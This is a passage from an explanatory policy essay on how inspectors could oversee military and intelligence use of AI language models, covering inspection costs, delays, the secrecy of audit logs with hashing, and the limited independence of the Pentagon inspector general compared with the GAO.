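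An AI developer also has much less bargaining power than the US government has when it sells arms. Washington can delay the next shipment or withhold spare parts if a buyer refuses an inspection, and few buyers have an equally good alternative. A developer that insisted on inspections might lose the contract to a competitor that didn't.

### Costs, delays and new secrets

The inspections need not be expensive. If two people spent two weeks a year on each of 60 offices, the work would take 240 person-weeks, or about five full-time inspectors. Finding qualified inspectors would be harder than paying them, because they would need to understand language models and hold high-level clearances. The Pentagon's recent priorities also make it less likely to expand oversight. The Senate committee's draft would give the Pentagon's operational testing office new work on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's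 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

Delay matters more in case B than in case A. If an inspector finds the profiles after six months, the office can still delete them and stop making more. A review of a drone attack can't help anyone the attack killed by mistake, though it could keep the same system out of the next operation. To avoid slowing a strike, the software should save its records automatically so that inspectors can read them later.

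A complete log would itself be a valuable secret. A spy who copied it would learn what American analysts want to know, what they already know and where the model has failed, which is more than the spy could learn from most single offices. In case A, the log would also preserve the profiles of the people the surveillance term was supposed to protect. Each office could limit what a single theft would reveal by keeping its log on its own network and sending out only the hashes. Inspectors would then have to travel to the logs, and the Pentagon would need to set a date for deleting old entries.

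The inspector general's limited independence is a more serious problem. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. That September, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, which requires giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons, but did not reinstate anyone. The defense secretary can also stop an investigation that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if the secretary judges that stopping it is necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. An investigation of case B would almost certainly need operational plans, and one of case A might well need intelligence files.

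The GAO is better protected because it belongs to Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. But it has less power to obtain intelligence records, and cannot sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. A contract could name both bodies and require that each receive the daily hash. If the president dismissed the inspector general during an investigation, the GAO or the next inspector general could still tell whether anyone had altered the records in the meantime.
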